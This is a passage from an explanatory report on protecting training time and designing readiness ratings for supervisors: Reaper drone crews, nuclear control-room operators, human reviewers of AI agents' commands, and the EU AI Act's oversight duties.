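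The squadron needs seven more pilots, not four, because the new pilots must also train, stand guard and fill in forms. If they do as much of this as everyone else, each pilot has 32 hours a week left for missions. The squadron flies 1,800 mission hours a week, so it needs 57 pilots (1,800 ÷ 32, rounded up).

The squadron could instead hire civilians for the guard duty and cleaning. This work takes 300 hours a week, so about eight civilians working 40 hours each could do it. Every pilot would gain six hours a week, more than the squadron wanted. Eight civilian salaries may well cost less than seven newly trained pilots, and the civilians could start much sooner.

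A third option is to fly fewer missions. Cutting them by 10% would free 3.6 hours per pilot and nearly double training time without hiring anyone. But commanders would have to go without some of the missions they wanted, which may be unacceptable in wartime.

The formula gives the wrong staffing level if the hours entered into it are wrong. In a 2020 audit of Air Force drone crews, GAO found that the service had calculated how many instructors it needed at Holloman Air Force Base from a 2009 course with 49 training days. By July 2019 the course had 83. Active-duty instructors could have provided only 47% of the teaching even if all their posts had been filled. They were actually providing 27% and contractors 53%, and the remaining 20% did not take place, so officials temporarily shortened the training. According to GAO, the Air Force now updates its estimate every year.

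### Half a month of training for each month in combat

Soldiers and airmen who deploy overseas normally get time at home afterwards, which the services call dwell. Air Force policy gave people two years at their home station for each year of certain deployments. Most drone pilots fly combat missions from bases in the United States, so the policy did not cover them, and they could keep flying those missions indefinitely.

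In October 2016 the general in charge of Air Combat Command drafted a request to give people in drone units half a month to concentrate on training for every month their unit spent in combat.

A unit on that schedule is in combat for two-thirds of the time. To keep the same number of missions going, the Air Force would need

(1 + 0.5) ÷ 1 = 1.5

times as many crews, an increase of 50%. But in March 2016 the same general had told a Senate subcommittee that dwell time would require the Air Force to increase its drone capability by 25 to 30 percent.

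He gave that estimate seven months before the draft, so he may have had a schedule with less dwell in mind. Growth of 25 to 30% would allow about a week of dwell after each month of combat. He may also have been counting instructors, staff and equipment, which would not all have to grow as fast as the combat crews. For example, if combat crews made up 55% of the total, increasing them by 50% would increase the total by 27.5%.

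Moving training out of the combat months would also free time for missions. If our pilot did her 4 hours of weekly training during dwell, she could fly 40 hours of missions a week in combat instead of 36. The squadron would then need only 35% more pilots, though their combat weeks would be no shorter. So the general's estimate was not necessarily wrong, but it would not have covered the draft schedule if every part of the drone force had to grow equally.

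The next table uses the same calculation to compare several schedules with one in which every crew is always on operations. The number of missions or shifts is the same in every schedule.

| Schedule | Time on operations | Time away | Extra crews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear control room with five crews | 4 weeks | 1 week | 25% |
| Air Force conventional drone squadrons, earlier rotation | 12 months | 4 months | 33% |
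| Air Combat Command draft, 2016 | 1 month | Half a month | 50% |
| Air Combat Command plan for October 2025 | 6 months | 6 months | 100% |
| Air Force Special Operations Command, from April 2024 | 6 months | 12 months | 200% |

Dwell, or time away from operations, covers leave, rest and military education as well as training, so a pilot with four months of dwell might spend only a few weeks practising emergencies.

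### From policy to practice

In January 2017, the Air Force's Chief of Staff approved a "combat-to-dwell" policy, under which a unit would concentrate on either combat or training at any one time. The Air Force did not plan to carry out the policy fully until fiscal year 2024 because it first had to find enough people, including those needed for a new wing.

The Air Force made slow progress. GAO's 2020 audit found that it had 908 pilots for 1,168 funded posts in August 2015, a gap of 22%, and 1,320 for 1,652 in September 2019, a gap of 20%. The number of pilots had grown by 45%, but posts had grown nearly as fast, partly to prepare for dwell. For sensor operators, the gap widened from less than 10% in fiscal year 2016 to 28%. A Reaper crew needs one pilot and one sensor operator, so extra pilots don't create extra crews without enough sensor operators.

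Officials told GAO that crews could still do only the training that fitted into combat missions. The Air Force also had no overall measure of whether recruitment and retention would produce enough people by 2024. The number of instructors at Holloman had recovered by 2017 but then fell again. In September 2019 the base had filled 75% of its pilot instructor posts and 58% of its sensor operator instructor posts.

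Monroe and Daniel report in *Changing the MQ-9 Employment Paradigm* that the 20th Attack Squadron left combat on 1 October 2020 for 60 days of recovery and training, the first operational Reaper squadron to do so. Other active-duty squadrons were to take their turns. Crews would practise missions they rarely flew, including air interdiction, which most of the Creech pilots had failed to complete in 2014. Monroe and Daniel are Air Force officers promoting the change, but their account shows that the Air Force used the time to train skills that crews lacked.

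Later, squadrons spent 12 months in combat and four months out of it. Creech Air Force Base's *20th Attack Squadron sets new training standard at Red Flag* says that two more squadrons would allow a change to six months in combat and six months out. Covering the same missions on that schedule would take 50% more crews, so two extra squadrons would be enough for a group that started with four.

By June 2024 the Air Force had put the policy into effect, according to documents that GAO reviewed. Officials said they now had enough people because requirements had fallen and retention was high. In May 2024 the Air Force had 15% more drone pilots than authorised posts, after shortages in 2015 and 2019. GAO judged that its recommendation about tracking progress was no longer valid and closed it.

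Some of that improvement cost money. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported an additional $3 billion for drone personnel and aircraft, without saying how much of it went towards dwell. The Air Force also raised its maximum retention bonus for drone pilots from $25,000 to $35,000 a year. After it introduced new payments for sensor operators, the share of first-term operators who re-enlisted rose from 42% in fiscal year 2017 to 64% in the first part of fiscal year 2019. The payments may have helped, although senior sensor operators told GAO that the amounts were too small to matter.

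Full staffing is weaker evidence about training. GAO accepted that the Air Force could monitor whether pilots had time to train by monitoring staffing, because the authorised number of pilots takes training into account. That is reasonable only if the number is right and units use the time for training. GAO also noted that the Air Force had given no evidence about pilots' workload. Neither the staffing figures nor the rotation schedule shows whether crews perform better after dwell. Finding out would require first-look tests before and after it.

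The two additional squadrons have since arrived, partly thanks to automation. Reapers used to need specialist crews near the runway to take off and land. They can now do both automatically, controlled by a distant crew over a satellite link, so these flights need fewer people, according to Nieberg (2026) in *Air Force reactivates Reaper drone squadron at Nevada base*. The 11th Attack Squadron, which had taught manual take-offs and landings, retrained in 18 weeks and flew its first combat mission on 13 October 2025, according to O'Shea in *11th ATKS officially becomes part of 25th ATKW*. The other squadron, the 42nd, returned in September 2025, according to the 25th Attack Wing. *Strategic Resurgence* (Barrow, 2026) describes its activation ceremony the following March.

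This was an easy way to supply crews, but it has a less obvious drawback. A pilot quoted by O'Shea regretted that the manual landing skill he had honed was being "thrust aside". If the automatic system can fail in a way that a skilled pilot could recover from, the Air Force has gained training time by giving up a skill that some crew might one day need.

New squadrons also don't add training time if commanders use them to fly more missions. O'Shea writes that the 11th joined combat as demand for the Reaper was increasing. In May 2026 the Air Force was still providing 56 combat lines, each a nearly continuous drone presence over one region, according to Military Times' *Air Force MQ-9 fleet drops to 135 aircraft after Iran combat losses* (2026). That is only slightly fewer than the 60 it flew in 2015. But the fleet was 54 aircraft short of its long-standing minimum of 189. If missions get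 priority for the remaining aircraft, crews in dwell may have to do more training in simulators.

It is unclear whether Air Combat Command began the six-month rotation in October 2025 as planned. The Air Force previously gave up training when it faced combat losses and rising demand, so the policy should be judged by whether squadrons still leave combat on time under those conditions.

### The training week in nuclear control rooms

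American nuclear power plants commonly solve the same problem with a much shorter cycle. Four crews averaging 42 hours each can staff a control room for all 168 hours of the week. A plant with five crews can therefore rotate them so that one trains while the other four cover the shifts. Each crew trains for a week about ten times a year, usually including time in a simulator of its own control room. Some plants have a sixth crew, which makes it easier to cover leave and sickness.

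Taking a crew off the shift roster for a training week has two advantages over asking crews to train when they can. An ordinary busy day doesn't cancel the crew's session, and all its members are free in the same week, so one person's absence doesn't stop the whole crew from practising. Operators must also keep up their training to keep their licences, which gives managers another reason not to use the training week for other duties.

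The main costs are the fifth crew, which gives the plant 25% more operators than it needs to cover its shifts, and a simulator and instructors. The plant can recover some of this if operators do other useful work in quiet parts of the week. If the plant is short of operators, managers may still be tempted to take people out of training to fill shifts.

Short cycles also leave less time for skills to fade between training periods. A nuclear operator goes about four weeks between training weeks. A Reaper pilot could go a year without practising for an engine failure on the 12-and-four schedule, and six months on the six-and-six schedule. Tatel's averages suggest that much of the pilot's skill would fade in either gap, so even a generous dwell period is unlikely to preserve it through a long combat period.

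Long training blocks are better for large exercises, which need a whole squadron and weeks of preparation. A sensible schedule would combine these blocks with a short drill every few weeks during the combat months. This would mean relaxing the rule that a unit does only one thing at a time, but an hour in a simulator costs far less than adding another squadron.

A company that reviews AI agents' commands can copy the rotation with few extra staff. Suppose it has ten fully occupied reviewers, each working 1,840 hours a year. If each spends 48 hours on the training plan described earlier, 1,792 hours remain for ordinary work. The company then needs 18,400 ÷ 1,792, or about 10.3, reviewers to do the same work. It could hire someone part-time or give the agents slightly less to do, though a squadron watching over troops often can't reduce its workload. The company should still put each reviewer's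 training sessions on the rota in advance, because a team with no spare time will otherwise cancel them in its first busy week.

### Limits on additional duties and mandatory courses

Leaders can also limit how much unrelated work supervisors do. But the limit gives little protection if leaders can lift it as soon as they need people, as the Army did with its 90-day limit in 2013, because that is when supervisors are most likely to lose training time.

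A cap on total hours also does not prevent badly timed duties. It would be better to set aside days when nobody in the crew can be given additional duties. This costs almost nothing if the guard roster is flexible. Otherwise the base has to pay someone else to guard the gate or leave some mowing undone.

Another approach is to cut mandatory courses on general subjects. In September 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed services to reduce mandatory training, for instance by requiring cybersecurity courses less often. This is inexpensive and probably popular, but supervisors would probably gain little time. If it saves our pilot 20 hours a year, she gains about 24 minutes a week. Less frequent cybersecurity training might also make her slightly more likely to open a malicious email.

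Twenty hours would be enough for several good simulator sessions if her squadron grouped them into whole afternoons and booked the rest of the crew. If they stay spread out as 24 spare minutes a week, they will probably go to paperwork or missions. Leaders also need to be careful about what they cut. Continuation training is mandatory too, so a squadron told to reduce its mandatory hours could drop an engine-failure drill as easily as an online course.

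## What a readiness rating should record and trigger

A readiness rating should show leaders which pilots can safely work alone on a given night, and a bad rating should limit what the pilot may do. Squadrons need such ratings even when they protect training time. The US Army, the US Air Force and American nuclear regulators each attach consequences to a lapse.

### The Army's readiness levels

The US Army's *Unmanned Aircraft System Commander's Guide and Aircrew Training Manual* (2014) describes the three readiness levels in use during GAO's audit. When a pilot joined a unit, the commander had 45 days to assign a level based on the pilot's records and, if necessary, a test flight. The commander could not start a recent graduate of the drone school above level three based on records alone.

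Pilots at level three could fly only with an instructor. To reach level two, they had to show an instructor that they were proficient in all the basic tasks. They had to do this separately for day and night flying, even though night flying is harder. At level one, a pilot was ready to join a regular crew.

Active-duty pilots had 90 days to complete each step. The clock stopped for leave, medical suspension, some kinds of travel or a lack of working aircraft. It kept running during guard duty at home, so a commander who sent a level-three pilot to guard a gate used up some of that pilot's 90 days.

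A pilot who had not flown for 180 days went back to level three for refresher training. A pilot who dropped a level because of poor flying had to pass only the failed tasks again.

Like other general currency rules, the 180-day limit could miss a pilot who flew often but never practised handling an engine failure. An annual evaluation might catch this, but her level could stay the same until then. The levels also did little good while the Army left them out of the reports that Forces Command used to choose units for deployment.

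### The Air Force's look-back

Under the US Air Force's *MQ-9—Aircrew Training* (2023), the manual for Reaper crews, a squadron checks each month how many qualifying sorties a crew member flew in the past month. If the total is too low, it checks the past three months. A crew member who fails both checks can lose "combat mission ready" status. Special operations crews are exempt from these checks.

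The manual illustrates this with an imaginary Captain Smith, who needs four sorties in one month or ten in three. He flies on 3 February and then leaves for two months of staff work. On 1 March he fails both the one-month and three-month checks. His commander wants to keep listing him as combat ready, so he puts Smith on probation instead of removing the status. The commander doesn't have to remove it until 1 April, after Smith has gone a month without flying. The squadron could therefore report Smith as combat ready throughout March, while he was doing staff work.

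The three-month check seems sensible, since a busy pilot should not lose her status over two weeks of illness. Probation is harder to defend here, because the commander knew that Smith would not be flying.

A look-back counts sorties without grading them, but other parts of the manual are stricter. A crew member who fails a periodic evaluation must lose combat-ready status. The manual also limits how long crew members can go without practising certain tasks, and the limits are shorter for inexperienced people. For example, crews who launch and land Reapers over a direct radio link must practise a simulated engine failure every 30 days if inexperienced and every 45 days if experienced. Anyone who misses the limit may not launch or land the aircraft unsupervised.

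Crews who fly the missions over a satellite link have no such limit in the manual's currency tables, although a separate memorandum sets their minimum simulator training. Every month, they must either complete a simulator session or attend a session in which one person describes an emergency and the others talk through what they would do. They cannot fly if they do neither, but someone could satisfy the rule for months mainly by talking. In Kluge and Frank's experiments, going over a procedure without performing it preserved knowledge better than skill.

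### Nuclear operators' licences

*Operators' Licenses* (1987), in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), sets the rules for American nuclear operators. To remain active, a power-reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter in a job that requires the licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of shift work under another operator's direction, including a full plant tour and all required shift handovers, before working independently again.

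Operators must also pass a practical test every year and a written examination in each training cycle of up to two years. The practical test includes responding to alarms, controlling the plant in an emergency and working as part of the control-room team.

The regulation also lists 27 manoeuvres and failures for operators to practise. They must cover 12 every year, including a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power, and the rest every two years, including the malfunction of an automatic control system. Some plants may follow a different list, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can approve a programme based on a plant's own analysis of the job.

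The plant normally gives the tests under an NRC-approved programme, but the NRC can give them itself. If an operator fails, the NRC can require more training before the operator returns to work. The regulation does not require a first-look test.

| | Army levels | Air Force look-back and currency | Nuclear licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Proficiency in listed tasks | Recent sorties, time since certain tasks, evaluations | Shifts worked, practical test, written examination |
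| How often | On joining, at each step up, and yearly | Monthly look-back; limits of 30 to 60 days for tasks | Shifts every quarter; practical test every year; examination at least every two years |
| Who judges | Instructors and the unit's commander | Squadron commander, instructors and examiners | The plant, under an NRC-approved programme, or the NRC |
| What follows a lapse | Flying only with an instructor after 180 days away | Probation or loss of status; supervision for a lapsed task | 40 supervised hours before resuming work |

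Judged by its design, the nuclear system is the best of the three for supervisors, because it tests rare failures directly and gives an outside body power over the result. The rules themselves are not evidence that operators perform better because of them.

### What to put in the rating

None of these systems would reliably show that our drone pilot handles an engine failure well when briefed beforehand but poorly without warning. A better rating can combine the useful parts of all three systems with a first-look test.

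A readiness rating should have a separate entry for each person and each important task. A single level for our pilot would hide the difference between her excellent surveillance work and her weaker handling of engine failures. Air Force squadrons already publish a monthly list of who holds which special qualifications. The list of rated tasks can be short if it concentrates on those that are rare in daily work and dangerous to get wrong.

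Each entry needs the date the person last did the task unaided. The Air Force lets Reaper instructors stay current in some tasks, such as handing an aircraft over to another crew, by teaching those tasks, so an instructor could stay current in them for a year while only watching students. The entry should also show the person's first-look score next to the date.

The examiner should be someone who does not need the person being tested to fill a shift. An Air Force squadron commander decides whether to certify a pilot and also has missions to fill, whereas the NRC does not have to find a replacement when an operator fails. A small organisation could have someone in another team score a recording of the test.

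Reports to senior leaders should list small units separately and state how many people can do each task alone. If a squadron reports that 31 of its 50 pilots meet the engine-failure standard, its leaders can see the problem.

A restriction should start automatically when a test is overdue or a score is too low. It should cover only the task being tested, as with the Reaper crews who may not launch or land unsupervised. It should end once the person has done some supervised work and then handled a new fault unaided.

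Our pilot's entry might read: "Engine failure, 12 May, first attempt 66, standard 70, examiner from another squadron. Flies only with a qualified pilot beside her until she passes."

### Three reviewers with a good average

Suppose three reviewers at a company, Ruth, Imran and Tom, approve commands from AI agents. The company requires each reviewer to catch at least 90% of seeded errors (harmless test commands that look dangerous) and to score at least 70 on the first attempt at a failure drill. It holds drills every 13 weeks. The figures are invented.

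| Measure | Ruth | Imran | Tom | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests reviewed this year | 10,800 | 11,200 | 14,000 | 36,000 |
| Seeded errors caught | 48 of 48 | 47 of 48 | 36 of 48 | 91% |
| Weeks since last drill | 5 | 9 | 30 | |
| First attempt at that drill | 92 | 88 | 51 | 77 |
| Score after coaching | 95 | 93 | 85 | 91 |

The team meets both standards on average, but Tom meets neither. He has missed two drills because he was covering for colleagues in busy weeks. A manager who looked only at the number of requests would probably think he was the most practised of the three.

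Tom caught 75% of the seeded errors. Allowing for luck, his true rate is probably between 60% and 86%, which is still below the standard. If each reviewer received ten real destructive commands a year, Tom would let two or three through, while Ruth and Imran would probably catch all of theirs. Tom's score of 51 is also seven months old, and he may have got worse since.

Tom should not approve dangerous commands alone. When he is asked to approve a command that deletes or exports data, the company's software could send it to a second reviewer, while he continues to approve the rest. If five of his 60 daily requests involve such commands and each takes three minutes to check, the second reviewer would spend 15 minutes a day on them.

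To lift the restriction, the company could coach him, wait a week, and then give him a drill with a new fault and a batch of commands with fresh seeded errors. Until then, it should report that two of its three reviewers can supervise alone, so managers also know they have little cover if Ruth falls ill.

### What EU law asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for people who oversee "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. As enacted in 2024, Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, notice anomalies, interpret output, and override or stop the systems. The design must also enable overseers to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system.

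Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need.

Neither article specifies a test, a pass mark or an interval for refresher training. A deployer could train someone once and argue years later that the person still had the necessary training. The requirement for "competence" is stricter, because a person who can no longer recognise a failure is hardly competent. But the deployer decides how to check competence, and could skip the check until something went wrong.

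The high-risk duties do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The delay is 16 months for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and 12 months for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes. The duties therefore start on 2 December 2027 for those uses and on 2 August 2028 for those products.

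Article 4, on AI literacy, covers more than high-risk systems. It originally required organisations to ensure that staff and others who used AI for them knew enough about it. Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* describes a November 2025 proposal to replace this mandatory duty. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including organisational requirement entered into force* reports that the law that entered into force in July addresses the literacy obligation, so employers should check the amended wording before relying on the old one. The original version had no test or interval either, and a general understanding of how AI goes wrong would not show that Tom can spot a bad command.

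An agent that tidies a company's database is probably not high-risk under the Act, so Article 26 may never apply to reviewers like him. EU regulators could hardly copy the NRC's numbers for high-risk systems, because a hiring tool and a medical device fail so differently. They could copy its method by asking each deployer to propose a test, an interval and a restriction for approval. Approving thousands of these plans would be expensive, so it might make sense to start with the systems whose failures do the most harm.

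### Gaming, cost and waivers

People will try to satisfy whatever the rating counts. A Reaper crew member can log up to three qualifying sorties in 24 hours, so someone who needs four a month could finish in two days and fly none for the rest of the month. First-look tests are harder to game, but reviewers could still warn each other about that month's seeded errors.

The nuclear regulation forbids anything that affects the fair running of a test, even unintentionally. Plants must keep the examination papers and operators' answers until the licence comes up for renewal, and the NRC can revoke a licence over a false statement. A company could protect its own drills in a similar way, and cheaply, by letting the examiner choose each fault at random and keeping a recording of the drill.

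A restriction also gives people more reason to cheat. Airline pilots do not fail because of a poor first look, so they have little to gain by hiding one. If Tom could lose his bonus over a score of 51, he might ask a friend what the session would include. The restriction should therefore be brief and have no effect on pay. A company that can't promise this might get more honest results by using first-look scores only to schedule the next session. It could base restrictions on overdue sessions and on tests after coaching, although it would catch fewer people like Tom.

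The three reviewers should be doing four drills a year anyway, so testing them would add only the time an outside examiner spends on the recordings, which is six hours a year at half an hour each. Giving each pilot in a squadron of 50 a half-hour test every three months would take 100 hours of examiners' time a year. The squadron can spare that time in most years, but less easily when it is already short of instructors. It could save time by retesting only failed tasks, as the Army did, and by testing pilots less often after several good scores.

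Staff shortages are a more serious difficulty, because the people who lapse have often been too busy to train. If ten of a squadron's 50 pilots lapse in the same month and cannot fly alone, the other 40 may have to fly 25% more and miss their own training. Leaders will then want to waive the restrictions. The 2023 Reaper manual dropped an earlier ban on using contingency operations as a reason to reduce training requirements. A requirement can fall to zero for someone who has logged only such operations. The manual forbids commanders to use reductions to hide poor training or planning, but crews who fly only operations are the most likely to need the training.

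Squadrons can prevent some of this by spreading test dates over the year and warning people a month before a rating expires. If a leader still wants an exception, someone outside the unit should have to approve it, and it should expire within days. Only the NRC can exempt a nuclear operator from its licensing rules, and only if the exemption will not endanger life or property. Air Force commands must report waivers of the Reaper manual's requirements within 72 hours.

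The exception should not change the rating. If the entry reads "below standard, may fly alone until Friday", the next leader can see the weakness and the decision to accept it. That decision is sometimes right, since troops under fire are probably better off with a rusty drone pilot than with none. Letting Tom approve deletions alone is much harder to justify, because the agent can usually wait.
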